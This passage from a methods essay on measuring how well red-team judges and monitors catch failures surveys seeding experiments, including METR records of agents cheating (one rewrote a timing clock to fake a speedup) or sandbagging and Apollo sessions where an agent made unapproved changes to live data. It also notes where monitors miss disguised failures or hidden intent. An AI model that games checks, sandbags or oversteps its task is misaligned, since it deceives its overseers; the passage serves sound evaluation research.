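7. Remove the seeds before calculating the failure rate. If a run has 2,000 outputs with no confirmed failure and the judge flags 48 of 60 seeds, leaving the seeds in would produce a reported failure rate of 2.3%.

Confirmation matters because a planted flaw may not be a real one. In *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, Chang and Zhu (2026) audited a system that turns spoken Japanese care reports into structured notes. Software had planted 69 omissions and fabrications in 47 synthetic notes. Human reviewers checked 31 of the planted errors and rejected nine as not real errors. If a red team's seeds were equally unreliable, a judge that applied the criteria perfectly would flag only 71% of them, and the testers would wrongly blame the judge for missing the rest. Only one person reviewed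 each error, so some of the rejections may be mistakes, which is a reason to use several reviewers per seed.

The same audit shows how careless record-keeping can produce a recall figure for a judge that nobody tested. The system displayed the planted errors under the name "judgeCards", but nobody had kept any judge's output for these notes. Chang and Zhu calculated that the system's scoring code would still produce a precision of 0.710 and a recall of 0.218 from those records. The precision was the share of planted errors that reviewers accepted, 22 of 31. The recall was the same 22 divided by 101, which is the 22 plus 79 errors that reviewers added themselves. Chang and Zhu recommend separate records for the planted errors, the judge's outputs, the human decisions on those outputs, and anything else people find. The code also returned a perfect score of 1.0 when there was nothing to score,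 so a harm category with no seeds should be left blank in the report.

Testers also shouldn't tell the judge to look for planted items. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) planted absurd claims in academic documents, asked a language model to find them, and increased its workload. The model made up plausible absurdities of its own. A red-team judge that is told about the seeds might also flag more than it normally would, and its recall on the seeds would then be a poor estimate of its recall in an ordinary run.

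### Safe look-alikes

A judge that flags everything catches every seed. To expose such a judge, testers add safe look-alikes, outputs that resemble failures but are acceptable under the criteria. Examples include a refusal that repeats the harmful request, a news summary of a poisoning, and a story about a bomb-maker that contains no usable instructions. Reviewers confirm that each look-alike is safe and each seed is harmful.

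Real red-team tools have counted refusals that quote the request as successful jailbreaks. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many jailbreaks, but when people read the outputs, most were proper refusals that quoted the harmful phrase the scorer was searching for. The paper puts the recall of the pattern-matching scorers that come with most such tools at about 0.9 and their false-alarm rate at about 0.3. A scorer like this would look excellent if tested only on seeds, but if 1% of outputs were failures, only about 3% of its flags would be real.

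Testers can subtract the share of look-alikes flagged from the share of seeds flagged. The difference, called Youden's J, is zero for a judge that flags everything. In a simulation of certification, Feng and colleagues held the judge's recall at 0.95 and raised its false-alarm rate from 5% to 75%. At 50%, testing with the judge's labels was no better than testing with the human labels alone.

Look-alikes are harder to grade than most safe outputs, so the judge's false-alarm rate on them will usually be higher than its rate on the whole stream. It would be a mistake to use the look-alike rate in the Rogan–Gladen correction as if it described ordinary outputs.

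Look-alikes are also useful when an editing model has made the seeds. The edits may leave traces, such as a change of style halfway through, and a judge could learn to flag those traces. If the same editor makes harmless changes of similar size to other outputs, these look-alikes will carry the same traces, and a judge that reacts to the editing will flag them too.

### Where seeds come from

The most natural seeds are failures from earlier exercises, since a real model produced them in response to a real attack. Pfleeger suggests basing planted software errors on records of similar past projects, but warns that seemingly similar projects may differ in unexpected ways. A bigger problem in red teaming is that most archived failures are there because a judge flagged them. If the same judge, or a closely related one, grades them as seeds, it will catch nearly all of them and its measured recall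 will be far too high. Failures that people found by reading unflagged outputs are much more useful, though there are fewer of them.

A less guarded model can supply many seeds, including in categories where the tested model has never been known to fail. Testers might use a version of the tested model from before safety training, or an open model whose refusals they have disabled. But the judge may find one model's failures easier to detect than another's. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two systems have the same true attack success rate, but one has an expected measured rate of 0.46 and the other 0.60, purely because the judge's error rates differ between them. In a real case, the HarmBench classifier had much lower recall on Llama-3 than on Llama-2. A model without safeguards may also comply openly, while a guarded model might refuse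 in its first sentence and give the harmful details later. In that case, seeds from the unguarded model would overstate recall.

The third option is to edit safe outputs so that they contain a failure. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) did this on a large scale to compare 16 language models as judges of coding agents, which are models that write and run code for a user. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, started with real coding sessions, some collected internally and some from a public dataset called SWE-chat. A language model then edited a targeted failure into each session. There were five types:

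- exposed passwords or keys
- ignored instructions
- exposed personal data
- deletions that the user had not authorised
- other safety and security problems

Apollo instructed the editing model to keep the sessions realistic, and a filter then removed implausible ones, such as those where the editor had written the result of a command that the agent never issued. The final set contained 2,904 sessions. Each judge read a whole session and scored its severity from 1 to 10. The judge was told which type of failure to grade, but not what the editor had inserted, where it was, or how severe it was meant to be.

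The editor's intended severity could be wrong, so Apollo did not use it as the answer key. Several models that were given information about the inserted failure scored, reviewed and corrected each session in stages. Apollo adjusted this process until it agreed with the team's judgement in 99 of the 100 sessions they checked by hand. The final labels still came from language models, and Apollo acknowledges that this makes the comparison partly circular. It seems safer to have people confirm every red-team seed, which is practical for sixty seeds but not for 2,904.

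A red team would need to make two other changes. It should tell the judge which type of failure to look for only if the judge gets the same hint in normal use, because the hint probably makes the failure easier to find. The team also needs a cutoff that turns each severity score into a flag or a pass. Apollo instead reported how closely the scores matched the reference labels, measured by rank order and average error.

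Editing lets testers control the category and position of each failure while keeping the surrounding material real. It covers the most severe failures least well. Only 45 of Apollo's sessions had the top severity score, because it is hard to insert a catastrophe believably into an ordinary coding session. Apollo also cautions that the mix of failures reflects its own choices about what to insert.

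An edited seed should contain just one failure. In *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026), researchers inserted rule violations into the records of trading agents and asked two language models to find them. Deepseek-v4-pro reported the target violation 93% of the time when it was the only defect, but 30% of the time when there was a second. For glm-5, the rate fell from 78% to 32%. Also, if a safe output has a minor flaw before editing, the judge may flag the seed because of that flaw, and the testers will credit the judge with catching the failure they inserted.

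### How many seeds to use

If the judge catches all m seeds, the lower limit on its recall at 95% confidence is

0.05^(1/m)

A judge with recall below 0.74 would catch ten seeds out of ten less than 5% of the time, so catching all ten supports a recall of at least 0.74. Catching 59 out of 59 supports a recall of at least 0.95. The calculation is the same as for a clean run with a perfect judge, except that it counts missed seeds instead of failures.

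Judges do miss seeds, and each miss raises the number of seeds needed. The table gives the minimum for each level of recall at 95% confidence.

| Recall to support | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Testers have to choose the number of seeds before they see the results. If the judge misses one of 59, the lower limit on its recall falls to 0.92, and a team might add another 34 seeds and hope for no more misses. A team that keeps adding seeds until the judge passes will approve poor judges more than 5% of the time.

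You also need more seeds when you use recall to bound the failure rate. If you split the 5% error allowance evenly between recall and the zero count, the judge has to catch 72 out of 72 seeds to support a recall of at least 0.95, and catching ten out of ten supports only 0.69.

Grading the same seed several times provides less evidence than grading several different seeds. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), researchers planted a flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models and had a language model audit each one three times. The language model found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. But the three runs on each prediction model always agreed, so the researchers counted 24 observations and reported an interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. Treating the runs as 72 independent observations would have raised the lower end to about 88%. Counting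 twenty rewordings of one harmful answer as twenty seeds is likely to overstate the evidence in the same way.

A team that wants to support a recall of at least 0.95 separately in each of ten harm categories needs at least 590 seeds. Confirming those seeds may take reviewers longer than the rest of the exercise, so many teams will have to accept a weaker lower limit on recall for most categories.

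### Seeds are failures that somebody recognised

The main objection to seeding is that every seed is a failure that somebody noticed, while real misses are more likely to be failures that are hard to notice. If the judge tends to miss the same failures as people do, its recall on seeds will overestimate its real recall, and adding more seeds of the same kind won't correct this.

Rome Air Development Center's *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), written for the US Air Force, points out that if some errors are inherently hard to find, a seeding estimate in practice covers only the easier ones. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, illustrates this with wardens who tag 1,000 chub and return them to a lake. Anglers then catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones, which suggests that the lake has about 6,000 untagged chub. The wardens cannot use the tagged chub to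 count trout unless trout are just as easy to catch. Likewise, testers cannot use planted errors to count real ones unless the real ones are just as easy to find. Wardens could tag trout instead, but testers cannot tag failures that nobody has found.

In an extreme case, the seeds may come from the same rules as the detector. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes software that scans the records of AI agents and removes passwords and keys. Its developers tested it on artificial credentials shaped to match the scanner's 14 rules. They acknowledge that this tests whether the scanner removes what it was built to recognise, not whether its rules cover the credentials that real agents encounter. A red team that writes its seeds from the judge's list of prohibited content would have the same problem.

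The size of the error depends on the mix of failures. Suppose that a judge catches 95% of overt failures, such as a plain list of steps for making a weapon. It catches only 10% of disguised ones, such as the same steps spread through a short story. If 90% of the seeds are overt, the expected seed recall is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865

Now suppose that the model's own failures are 20% overt and 80% disguised, perhaps because safety training has removed most of the obvious ones. The judge's recall on them is

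0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27

For 2,000 clean outputs, a recall of 0.865 gives an upper bound of 0.17% on the failure rate, and a recall of 0.27 gives 0.55%. The first bound is too low by a factor of more than three, even though the testers labelled and counted correctly. Using 6,000 seeds instead of 60 would only make the estimate of 0.865 more precise.

Other measures of a judge's performance also change with the sample. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) audited an automatic grader that looks for unsupported assertions, first on a representative sample of responses and then on one that deliberately included more hard cases. The grader's precision differed between the two. The reference labels came from another language model, so the result is weaker evidence than a comparison with human labels.

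### Three ways to reduce the problem

If testers know the mix of real failures, they can measure recall separately on overt and disguised seeds, then average the two, weighted by each type's share of real failures. With a 20/80 mix of real failures, this gives a recall of 0.27, whatever mix of seeds they used. But the real mix is hard to find out, because a clean run has no confirmed failures to count.

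The mix of failures found in earlier exercises is an unreliable substitute for the true mix because the judge catches some types more often than others. Suppose there are 200 overt failures and 800 disguised ones, and the judge catches 190 and 80 of them. The confirmed failures are then 70% overt, and reweighting with that figure gives a recall of 0.70. Testers can correct the mix by dividing each count by the judge's recall for that type, which gives 190/0.95 = 200 overt failures and 80/0.10 = 800 disguised ones. This applies Mills's estimator to each type separately. The correction requires enough confirmed disguised failures to count, and if the judge has never caught one, the estimate for that type is again zero.

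The Air Force report works through a similar case with made-up numbers. In a program with easy, medium and hard errors, testing yields estimates of 1,200 easy errors and 600 medium ones. The second round of testing finds no hard errors, so there is no estimate for those. The report then assumes the analyst already knows that 60% of the errors are easy, 30% are medium and 10% are hard. The 1,200 easy errors therefore imply 2,000 in total, of which 200 are hard, but all the information about the hard errors comes from the assumed proportions.

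Testers who don't know the mix can report recall separately for each stratum. In the example, they would report 0.95 for overt failures and 0.10 for disguised ones. Any mix of the two has a recall of at least 0.10, so the bound for 2,000 clean outputs is 1.5%, nearly nine times as high as the bound from the pooled seeds. This bound covers only the types of failure that were seeded, and the judge's recall could be lower than 0.10 on others. Still, separate strata seem the better default, because readers can see which types of failure the judge misses and can apply a different mix.

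A third approach is to find seeds independently of the judge. Pfleeger describes the software version, in which two teams test the same program separately. If the second team finds 30 errors and the first team also found 15 of them, the first team's recall is about 0.5. In red teaming, the judge takes the place of the first team, and human readers or user reports can take the place of the second.

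OpenAI has published a result of this kind. According to IT Brief UK, the company monitored tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months, and its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. These failures occurred naturally, so nobody chose them to suit the monitor. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of reports. If the reports were independent, ten would support a recall of at least 0.74, and 59 would support at least 0.95. The result also doesn't cover failures that employees didn't notice.

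Two finders can work separately and still miss the same kinds of failures. Suppose that human readers, like the judge, catch 95% of overt failures and 10% of disguised ones. From the same 1,000 failures they also find 270, and the judge has flagged about 188 of those. The estimated recall is 188/270, or 0.70, but the true recall is 0.27. The estimate can also be too low, which is the safer error for an upper bound. According to the Air Force report, two testers who use different techniques may find different errors and overlap too little, which lowers the estimated recall.

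The best independent seeds probably come from methods that don't rely on reading the output as the judge does. A tester might run code that a model wrote and discover that it deletes files, or plant a secret in a document and search the outputs for encoded copies. Such methods can find failures that look harmless when read, but they exist for only some kinds of harm. A tester can't, for example, run political misinformation to see whether it works.

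### Counting a seed as caught only at the end of the pipeline

The bound on the failure rate depends on the probability that a real failure reaches the report as a confirmed failure. The judge is only one place where a failure can get lost. Software also has to save the complete output and read the judge's reply correctly, the score has to reach the cutoff, and a human reviewer has to agree. Seeds should enter the stream immediately after the model's outputs do and pass through all these steps.

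A judge can notice a failure and still let it pass. In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a language model audited 23 packages of research material, each with a fault that researchers had inserted. It correctly labelled the fault critical in 22 of them, but did not lower the relevant score as far as its instructions required. In 17 of the 23, it also rounded the overall average up just enough to reach the threshold for acceptance. Recall would therefore be much lower if a tester counted rejections instead of written findings, and a red team that acts only on the final verdict needs the count of rejections. The paper recommends that language models list their findings and that ordinary code calculate the verdict from them.

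Apollo found the same pattern in individual sessions. In one, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent also ran a full production process and made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified the violation but gave it a 2, partly because the bug fix was correct and the process had finished without errors. With a cutoff of 7, this session would count as a miss.

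Software can lose failures too. A judge may refuse to grade an extremely harmful output or reply in the wrong format, and some pipelines might record either one as "safe". Chang and Zhu recommend storing the judge's raw reply and whether the software could read it. Seeds reveal this kind of loss only if they go through the same software, so a tester who grades them separately in a notebook will miss it.

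False alarms can lower recall at the review stage. The scorer in the earlier example catches 90% of failures and flags 30% of safe outputs. In a run of 2,000 safe outputs and 60 seeds, it would flag about 54 seeds and raise about 600 false alarms. If the reviewers had time to read only half of the flags, chosen at random, they would see about 27 seeds. The recall of the whole pipeline would then be about 0.45, even if the reviewers made no mistakes.

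Reviewers make mistakes, so they should get the flagged seeds unmarked. They shouldn't be the same people who confirmed the seeds at the start, who might recognise them. Suppose the judge flags 54 of 60 seeds and the reviewers confirm 48. The judge's recall is 0.90, but the pipeline's recall is 0.80. For 2,000 clean outputs, with the error allowance split evenly, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.23% using the judge's recall and 0.27% using the pipeline's. Testers should report the second bound, but they should also keep the count of seeds the judge flagged, since it shows that the judge missed six seeds and the reviewers missed another six. A better judge would recover only the first six.

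## What planting experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have seeded a red-team stream with confirmed harmful outputs and then reported how many the judge caught. Researchers have run the same kind of test on other material, planting a known error in an engineering solution, a results table, a trading record or an academic paper and asking a language model to find it. Few of these errors resemble harmful content, so the recall figures don't apply to red teaming. The experiments are more useful for showing what makes a judge miss errors, because the researchers control exactly what changes.

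### The same step with and without a defect

The cleanest design gives the judge each item twice, once with the defect and once without. Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026) did this in *ENGTRACE*, planting one defect in each of 120 sound solutions that language models had written to engineering problems. In 60 of them they changed one digit of an intermediate value, and in the other 60 they misstated a rule or formula but left every number alone. For example, one solution correctly calculates the hydraulic radius of a channel as area divided by perimeter, 6.48/7.5 = 0.864 m. The planted version gives the formula as perimeter divided by area but keeps the correct arithmetic.

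Each judge graded the step with the planted defect and the untouched step separately. A defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the defective step and passed the untouched one.

| Judge | Digit slips caught | Misstated rules caught | Untouched steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 52 of 60 | 22 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5 | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 0 of 120 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 43 of 60 | 16 of 51 | 0 of 111 |
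| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 0 of 120 |

MiMo's smaller totals leave out calls that returned no reply.

The two versions of a step differ only in the defect, so the defect is almost certainly why the judge flagged one and passed the other. Random variation between runs could produce a few such pairs, but it would also produce some flags on untouched steps, and there were none.

All four judges did far better on wrong digits than on misstated rules, so pooled recall again depends on the mix of errors. Claude Opus 4.5's recall would have been about 66% with nine wrong digits for every misstated rule, and about 19% with the ratio reversed. Recall also depends on whether "Other", a label judges could give to nonsense or irrelevant steps, counts as a flag. If it does, the best result on misstated rules rises from 22 to 33 of 60.

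Gull and colleagues planted the misstated rules because they had almost no natural ones. Experts had labelled 300 real solutions step by step and found 178 incorrect steps in solutions with correct final answers, but 175 of those steps were calculation slips. Planting let them measure recall on an error too rare to collect, though it can't show how often that error occurs in practice.

A judge can also catch fewer defects within a larger grading system than alone. One system used a panel that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, mainly when a solution matched too little of the reference solution. The system caught 9 of the 60 misstated rules, fewer than half as many as GPT-5 caught by itself. The planted defects didn't change a solution's numbers, so they didn't make the solution any more likely to reach the panel.

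Human experts did better on a different set of planted defects. Fifteen engineers reviewed the benchmark's problem templates, with four defective ones mixed into each branch of engineering, and every engineer rejected all four. But they knew that some templates were defective, and they solved a problem from each template by hand before seeing its solution. Every planted defect also showed a wrong number, so these defects were easier to spot than a misstated rule with correct arithmetic.

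### Right verdict, wrong defect

A judge can reject a flawed item without noticing the planted flaw. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) planted 553 faults in results tables from two machine-learning papers. Each fault changed one or two numbers so that a comparison the original paper relied on became false, for example by swapping a new method's score with its baseline's. The judge, gpt-6-luna, received the claim and the numbers and had to decide whether the claim held. A fault counted as caught only if the judge rejected the claim and cited a comparison the fault had affected.

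The judge correctly identified 342 of the 553 planted faults, or 62%. In 127 of the 211 misses, it correctly rejected the claim but cited a different violation. Many tables contained other violations, since 265 of the 553 unedited originals already contradicted the claim. If any correct rejection counted, recall would be 85%. A red team that records only "flagged" or "passed" would get this higher figure and credit the judge with finding seeds it never noticed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, which plants outdated clauses in answers about documents, also credits the judge only when it gives the right reason. It then subtracts the judge's false alarms on matched correct answers.

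He and colleagues also gave the judge a calculator. On the 484 faults for which both versions finished, the judge caught 307 without the calculator and 318 with it. The judge rarely used the calculator, so it could not have helped much. Some of the errors were very simple, such as accepting that 84.75 was greater than 84.77. An ordinary program that compared the numbers caught all 553 faults.

Neither version of the judge raised a false alarm on the 19 tables where the claim held. With so few controls, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

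When the judge graded the same 504 sets of evidence five times, its verdict changed at least once on 108 of them. The total number of faults it caught varied much less, by at most 14 between runs. Recall measured in one run can therefore be a fair estimate of how the judge performs in a single run, even if nobody can predict which faults it will miss.

### Two defects in one record

The steep falls in recall reported earlier for trading records, such as the one from 93% to 30%, need a qualification because they come from an older set of tasks in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*. The instructions for those tasks told the judge that exactly one record had been tampered with, so a judge might reasonably stop after reporting one violation, even though one tampered record can break two rules. The original answer key also listed only one of the two violations, so judges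 were penalised for correctly reporting the other.

A second experiment in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* removed the hint and told the judges that there might be no defects, one or several. It used 100 cases, 60 from trading and 40 from logs of an agent using software tools, each in three versions. In one trading case, a rule limits any single holding to 35% of the portfolio:

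- The clean version respects the limit and records any reduction made to do so.
- The version with one defect has an intended and an approved holding of 56%, so it breaks the limit.
- The version with two defects changes only the intended holding, to 28%. The approved 56% now breaks the limit and also differs from the intention without any record of why.

The target is the broken limit, and the table adds up the results over all 100 cases.

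| Judge | Clean records with any finding | Target reported, one defect | Target reported, two defects | Neither defect reported, two defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4-pro | 98 | 92 | 81 | 3 |
| glm-5 | 45 | 78 | 37 | 1 |

A second defect made the judges less likely to report the first in five of the six combinations of judge and source, and three of those falls were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On the tool-use logs, glm-5's rate of reporting the first defect fell from 100% to 48%, while deepseek-v4-pro's rose from 90% to 95%.

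Recall for individual violations can fall even when the judge still flags most flawed records. When a record had two defects, deepseek-v4-pro missed both in only three cases out of 100, and glm-5 in one. A red team that needs just one flag per output would have missed very few flawed outputs. A team that estimates recall separately for each harm category would have a bigger problem, because a judge that reports a privacy violation might not mention the malware in the same output.

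The recall figures mean little without the results on clean records. Deepseek-v4-pro had the higher recall, but only about one in seven of all its findings was correct. It reported a violation in 98 of the 100 clean records, so it would be useless as a pass-or-fail judge.

In the older tasks, naming the relevant rule in the prompt raised recall on records with two defects from 30% to 83% for deepseek-v4-pro and from 32% to 93% for glm-5. These results don't cover the effect on false alarms, but they support the warning about giving a judge hints it won't have in normal use.

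### Large batches

*When Auditors Fabricate* is the starkest example of a judge missing errors when it receives many papers at once. The researchers planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a typo, a claim with its direction reversed, and an absurdity such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain". They then asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers. It found 3 of 6 planted errors when it received one paper at a time, 18 of 30 in small batches and 4 of 144 in large ones. It also reported absurdities that it had made up, such as a "telepathic squirrel", all in the large batches.

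Batch size may not explain the drop in recall. The "large" batches had eight papers each, and one of the "small" batches had seven, in which the model found 15 of 21 errors. One extra paper seems unlikely to have cut recall from 71% to 3%. In every test the researchers gave the model web links rather than the text, so it may have failed to open the papers. They call this the main weakness of their design. They also ran each condition only once.

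*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested a judge that looks for errors in answers by comparing them with a source document. The judge caught 92% of the errors when it had only the right source. Adding 2, 5 or 10 irrelevant documents lowered its recall by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The judge graded one answer at a time, so the result doesn't show that grading ten answers together is safe, but it does make length alone a less convincing explanation for Gemini's collapse.

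Whatever the cause, a red team would notice such a collapse only if it graded its seeds in the same batches as everything else.

The headline overstates the evidence that plausible errors are harder to find. In the single-paper and small-batch tests, Gemini found 9 of 12 absurdities, 6 of 12 reversed claims and 6 of 12 typos. If all three types were equally easy to find, Gemini would still find at least 9 of the 12 absurdities about one time in seven by chance. "Dolphin choir" also accounted for more than half of the absurdities in the 60 papers, so these weren't independent tests. The engineering experiment provides much better evidence that the type of error matters, through the difference in how often wrong digits and misstated rules were found.

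### Recall at what false-alarm rate?

A judge can increase its recall just by flagging more text. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, the researchers gave the judge the wrong source document, which could not have helped it. Recall rose from 61% with no source to 76%, and false positives rose by 69%, because the judge flagged more text overall and some of the extra flags happened to fall on real errors. Kaur similarly argues that an entire red-team procedure provides no evidence about either a safe model or a dangerous one if it reports harm equally often from both.

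*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) therefore reports each recall figure with the share of correct or clean items that the judge flagged. The first experiment used natural defects in programs that a language model had written. These programs passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. The other experiments used steps of scientific programs, reports of computed results and tables of data. The judge in the table below is gpt-5.6-terra, and an item counts as flagged if the judge flagged it in at least one reading.

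| Material | Defects | Readings | Defective items flagged | Correct or clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General code | Natural | 8 | 30% of 110 | 16% of 150 |
| Scientific code, whole problem given as the task | Natural | 8 | 88% of 81 | 69% of 150 |
| Same code, one step given as the task | Natural | 8 | 73% of 81 | 36% of 150 |
| Reports with fabricated results | Planted | 4 | 92% of 25 | 16% of 74 |
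| Data tables | Planted | 4 | 46% of 140 | 3% of 140 |

The two rows on scientific code come from the same programs and differ only in how the task was described. Recall was 88% with the first description and 73% with the second. But the gap between defective and correct programs was 19 percentage points with the first description and 37 with the second, so the judge was better at telling them apart with the second description, despite lower recall.

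On general code, a single reading caught 10.7% of the defects, and eight readings together caught 30%. Eight readings would have caught about 60% if each had missed defects independently, so the judge tended to miss the same defects each time. For at least some of these, the written specification may not have made the correct behaviour clear. A red team that flags an output if the judge flags it in any of several readings should measure seed recall the same way, because the team can't work out the combined recall from a single reading.

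Software checks and the judge caught different planted faults. Dong fabricated 25 results by writing the same wrong number into the log, the results file and the report. Software that compared those files caught none of them, while the judge caught 23, usually by working out the answer from the code. Of the 140 faults planted in data tables, simple software caught 92, the judge caught 65, and together they caught 112. The judge flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 with a shuffled column.

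False-alarm rates can also be wrong, because supposedly clean items may have defects that nobody planted. The judge flagged 12 of the 74 clean reports, but Dong found that 8 of those had real defects accidentally introduced during construction. The false-alarm rate was therefore closer to 5% than 16%. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes an even larger discrepancy. Its researchers tried to induce a particular false claim in each answer and counted a false positive when the judge flagged an answer that had avoided it. Human reviewers checked 25 of these false positives and found that none were false alarms. In 22 cases, the answer had a different error. Red-team testers who use safe look-alikes should read every flag on them before counting it as a false alarm.

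### Can prompted failures stand in for natural ones?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, collected both kinds of failure in MALT, a dataset of records of AI agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of the records, an agent cheated on its task without being prompted to. In another 1,505, METR had instructed the agent to sandbag (deliberately underperform) or do something related, such as refuse certain tasks. METR also had people confirm that 1,014 other records were harmless, for use as controls.

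METR then asked language models to score the records, and set the cutoffs so that 5% of harmless ones would be flagged, about as many as its staff could review. The best judges caught 87% of the cheating and 78% of the sandbagging. The cheating was natural and the sandbagging was prompted, so the difference in recall doesn't show that natural failures are easier to catch. METR looked for natural sandbagging in its existing records and found no severe cases, and it had little success prompting agents to cheat. MALT therefore can't be used to compare a judge's recall on prompted and natural examples of the same failure.

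Both figures may be too high. METR found the natural cheating partly by looking for unusual scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", so the sample favours cases that are easier to recognise. Judges still missed some obvious ones. One agent changed the clock that timed its code to make the code appear a thousand times faster, and a judge gave the record a suspicion score of zero.

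Many of the agents prompted to sabotage the task mentioned that instruction in their reasoning, so METR had another model remove those remarks. METR ran every record with visible reasoning through the same model so that signs of editing wouldn't distinguish the prompted ones. The edited reasoning could still include a plain statement that the agent wanted to fail. The judges caught less of the sandbagging when METR hid the reasoning from them, but their results on cheating hardly changed. An agent that sabotaged its work without writing down its intention would probably be harder to catch.

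*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It tested one judge on false statements in clinical notes, using a score based on pairs of flawed and correct notes. The judge scored 0.94 on errors the researchers constructed and 0.83 on errors from a physician-curated collection. On missing facts, the judge detected more in real commercial notes than in notes with planted omissions, but it also raised many more false alarms. The real notes lacked about two facts each, while the planted ones lacked about one. A cutoff chosen on planted errors did not produce the same recall or false-alarm rate on real ones.

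The gap appears larger in the engineering experiment, though the comparison is rougher. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each caught 43 of 60 planted digit slips. On the panel that graded real solutions, they accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps they judged, excluding steps from solutions by Llama 3.1 70B. But the panel received a selected set of steps, which may have been harder to judge than a single altered digit.

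### Planted leaks and dangerous actions

A few experiments use outputs closer to those that worry red teams. *RedacBench* (2026) tests whether models can remove sensitive information from a text, and uses GPT-4.1-mini to judge whether a reader could still infer a given fact. When given the original texts and 8,053 facts known to be inferable from them, the judge missed 1.45%, a recall of 98.5%. With the supporting evidence removed, it wrongly said that 2.62% were still inferable. The recall figure covers only leaks in texts that nobody had tried to redact, whereas the judge's actual job is to find what survives in a partly redacted text, where the remaining clues may be much less direct. A red team that seeded only blatant failures would likewise not learn how well its judge catches subtle ones.

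*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants errors in the records of AI agents doing clinical tasks and compares each faulty record with its correct counterpart. It counts misses separately for the errors with the greatest potential for harm, since an average over all errors could hide those misses. It also separates errors that change the agent's final answer from those that don't, since a judge that reads only the answer may be unable to detect the second kind. A red team could build similar pairs by taking each confirmed harmful output, removing the detail that makes it harmful, and having the judge grade both versions.

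## Judge recall measured against human labels

Experiments with planted errors show what makes a judge miss them, but a red team also needs to know how well its judge catches the failures that models produce on their own. Several researchers have measured this by comparing a judge's grades with human labels on the same outputs.

### Four judges on 596 outputs

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 outputs from the validation set of HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark. Three people had labelled each output, and Gao used the majority label. One judge was the HarmBench classifier, and the other three were small general-purpose models that had to answer in one word whether the output complied with the request by providing harmful content.

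| Judge | Recall | Precision | Failures flagged | Safe outputs flagged | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.974 | 0.835 | 263 | 52 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.648 | 0.810 | 175 | 41 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.174 | 0.940 | 47 | 3 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.059 | 0.889 | 16 | 2 | 3% |

The last three columns are approximate and follow from Gao's rates, which imply that people labelled about 270 of the 596 outputs (45%) as failures. The earlier examples used the recalls of Qwen2.5-3B (0.06) and Phi-3.5-mini (0.65).

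Accuracy would not have shown that Qwen2.5-3B was the worst judge. The model agreed with the human label on 57% of outputs, while a judge that passed every output would have agreed on about 55%.

Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this lowers the rate from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure of 45%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers the rate from 8.4% to 7.9%, further from the human figure. As Gao points out, correcting for precision does not correct for low recall.

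The low figures may not hold for other general-purpose judges. Gao did not test any frontier models and did not tune the judges' instructions, whose wording may have caused some of the misses. The classifier also had an advantage because HarmBench's developers built this set of outputs to validate it.

A larger general-purpose model can make the opposite mistake and raise too many false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge AI agents that remember earlier tasks, and had a person check 855 pairs of outputs. Across three kinds of verdict, the judge's recall was between 0.95 and 1.00, but its precision was between 0.50 and 0.69. For one kind, it caught all 81 failures and raised 80 false alarms. The model, instructions and material all differed from Gao's, so we can't tell which of them explains the higher recall.

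Published miss rates sometimes use the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, based on 270 responses labelled by two safety experts. That rate is 26 misses divided by all 270 responses, including the safe ones. The reported precision implies that about 195 of the responses were failures, so the judge missed about 13% of the failures and its recall was about 0.87.

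The mistake is small here because most of the responses were failures. If only 1% of outputs were failures, a judge that missed every one would have a "false negative rate" of 1% by the same calculation.

### The same model with different instructions

Changing the judge's instructions can change its recall even if the underlying model stays the same. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six published methods for grading jailbreaks. Five of them need a general-purpose model, and Mu ran all five on the same one, a version of Qwen3.8-27B modified so that it would not refuse to read harmful text.

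One of the two test sets, JailMeter-Eva, contains 330 responses by GPT-4o mini, none of them an outright refusal. Human labelers marked 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The counts below follow from the scores Mu reports.

| Grading method | Failures flagged | Recall | Safe outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
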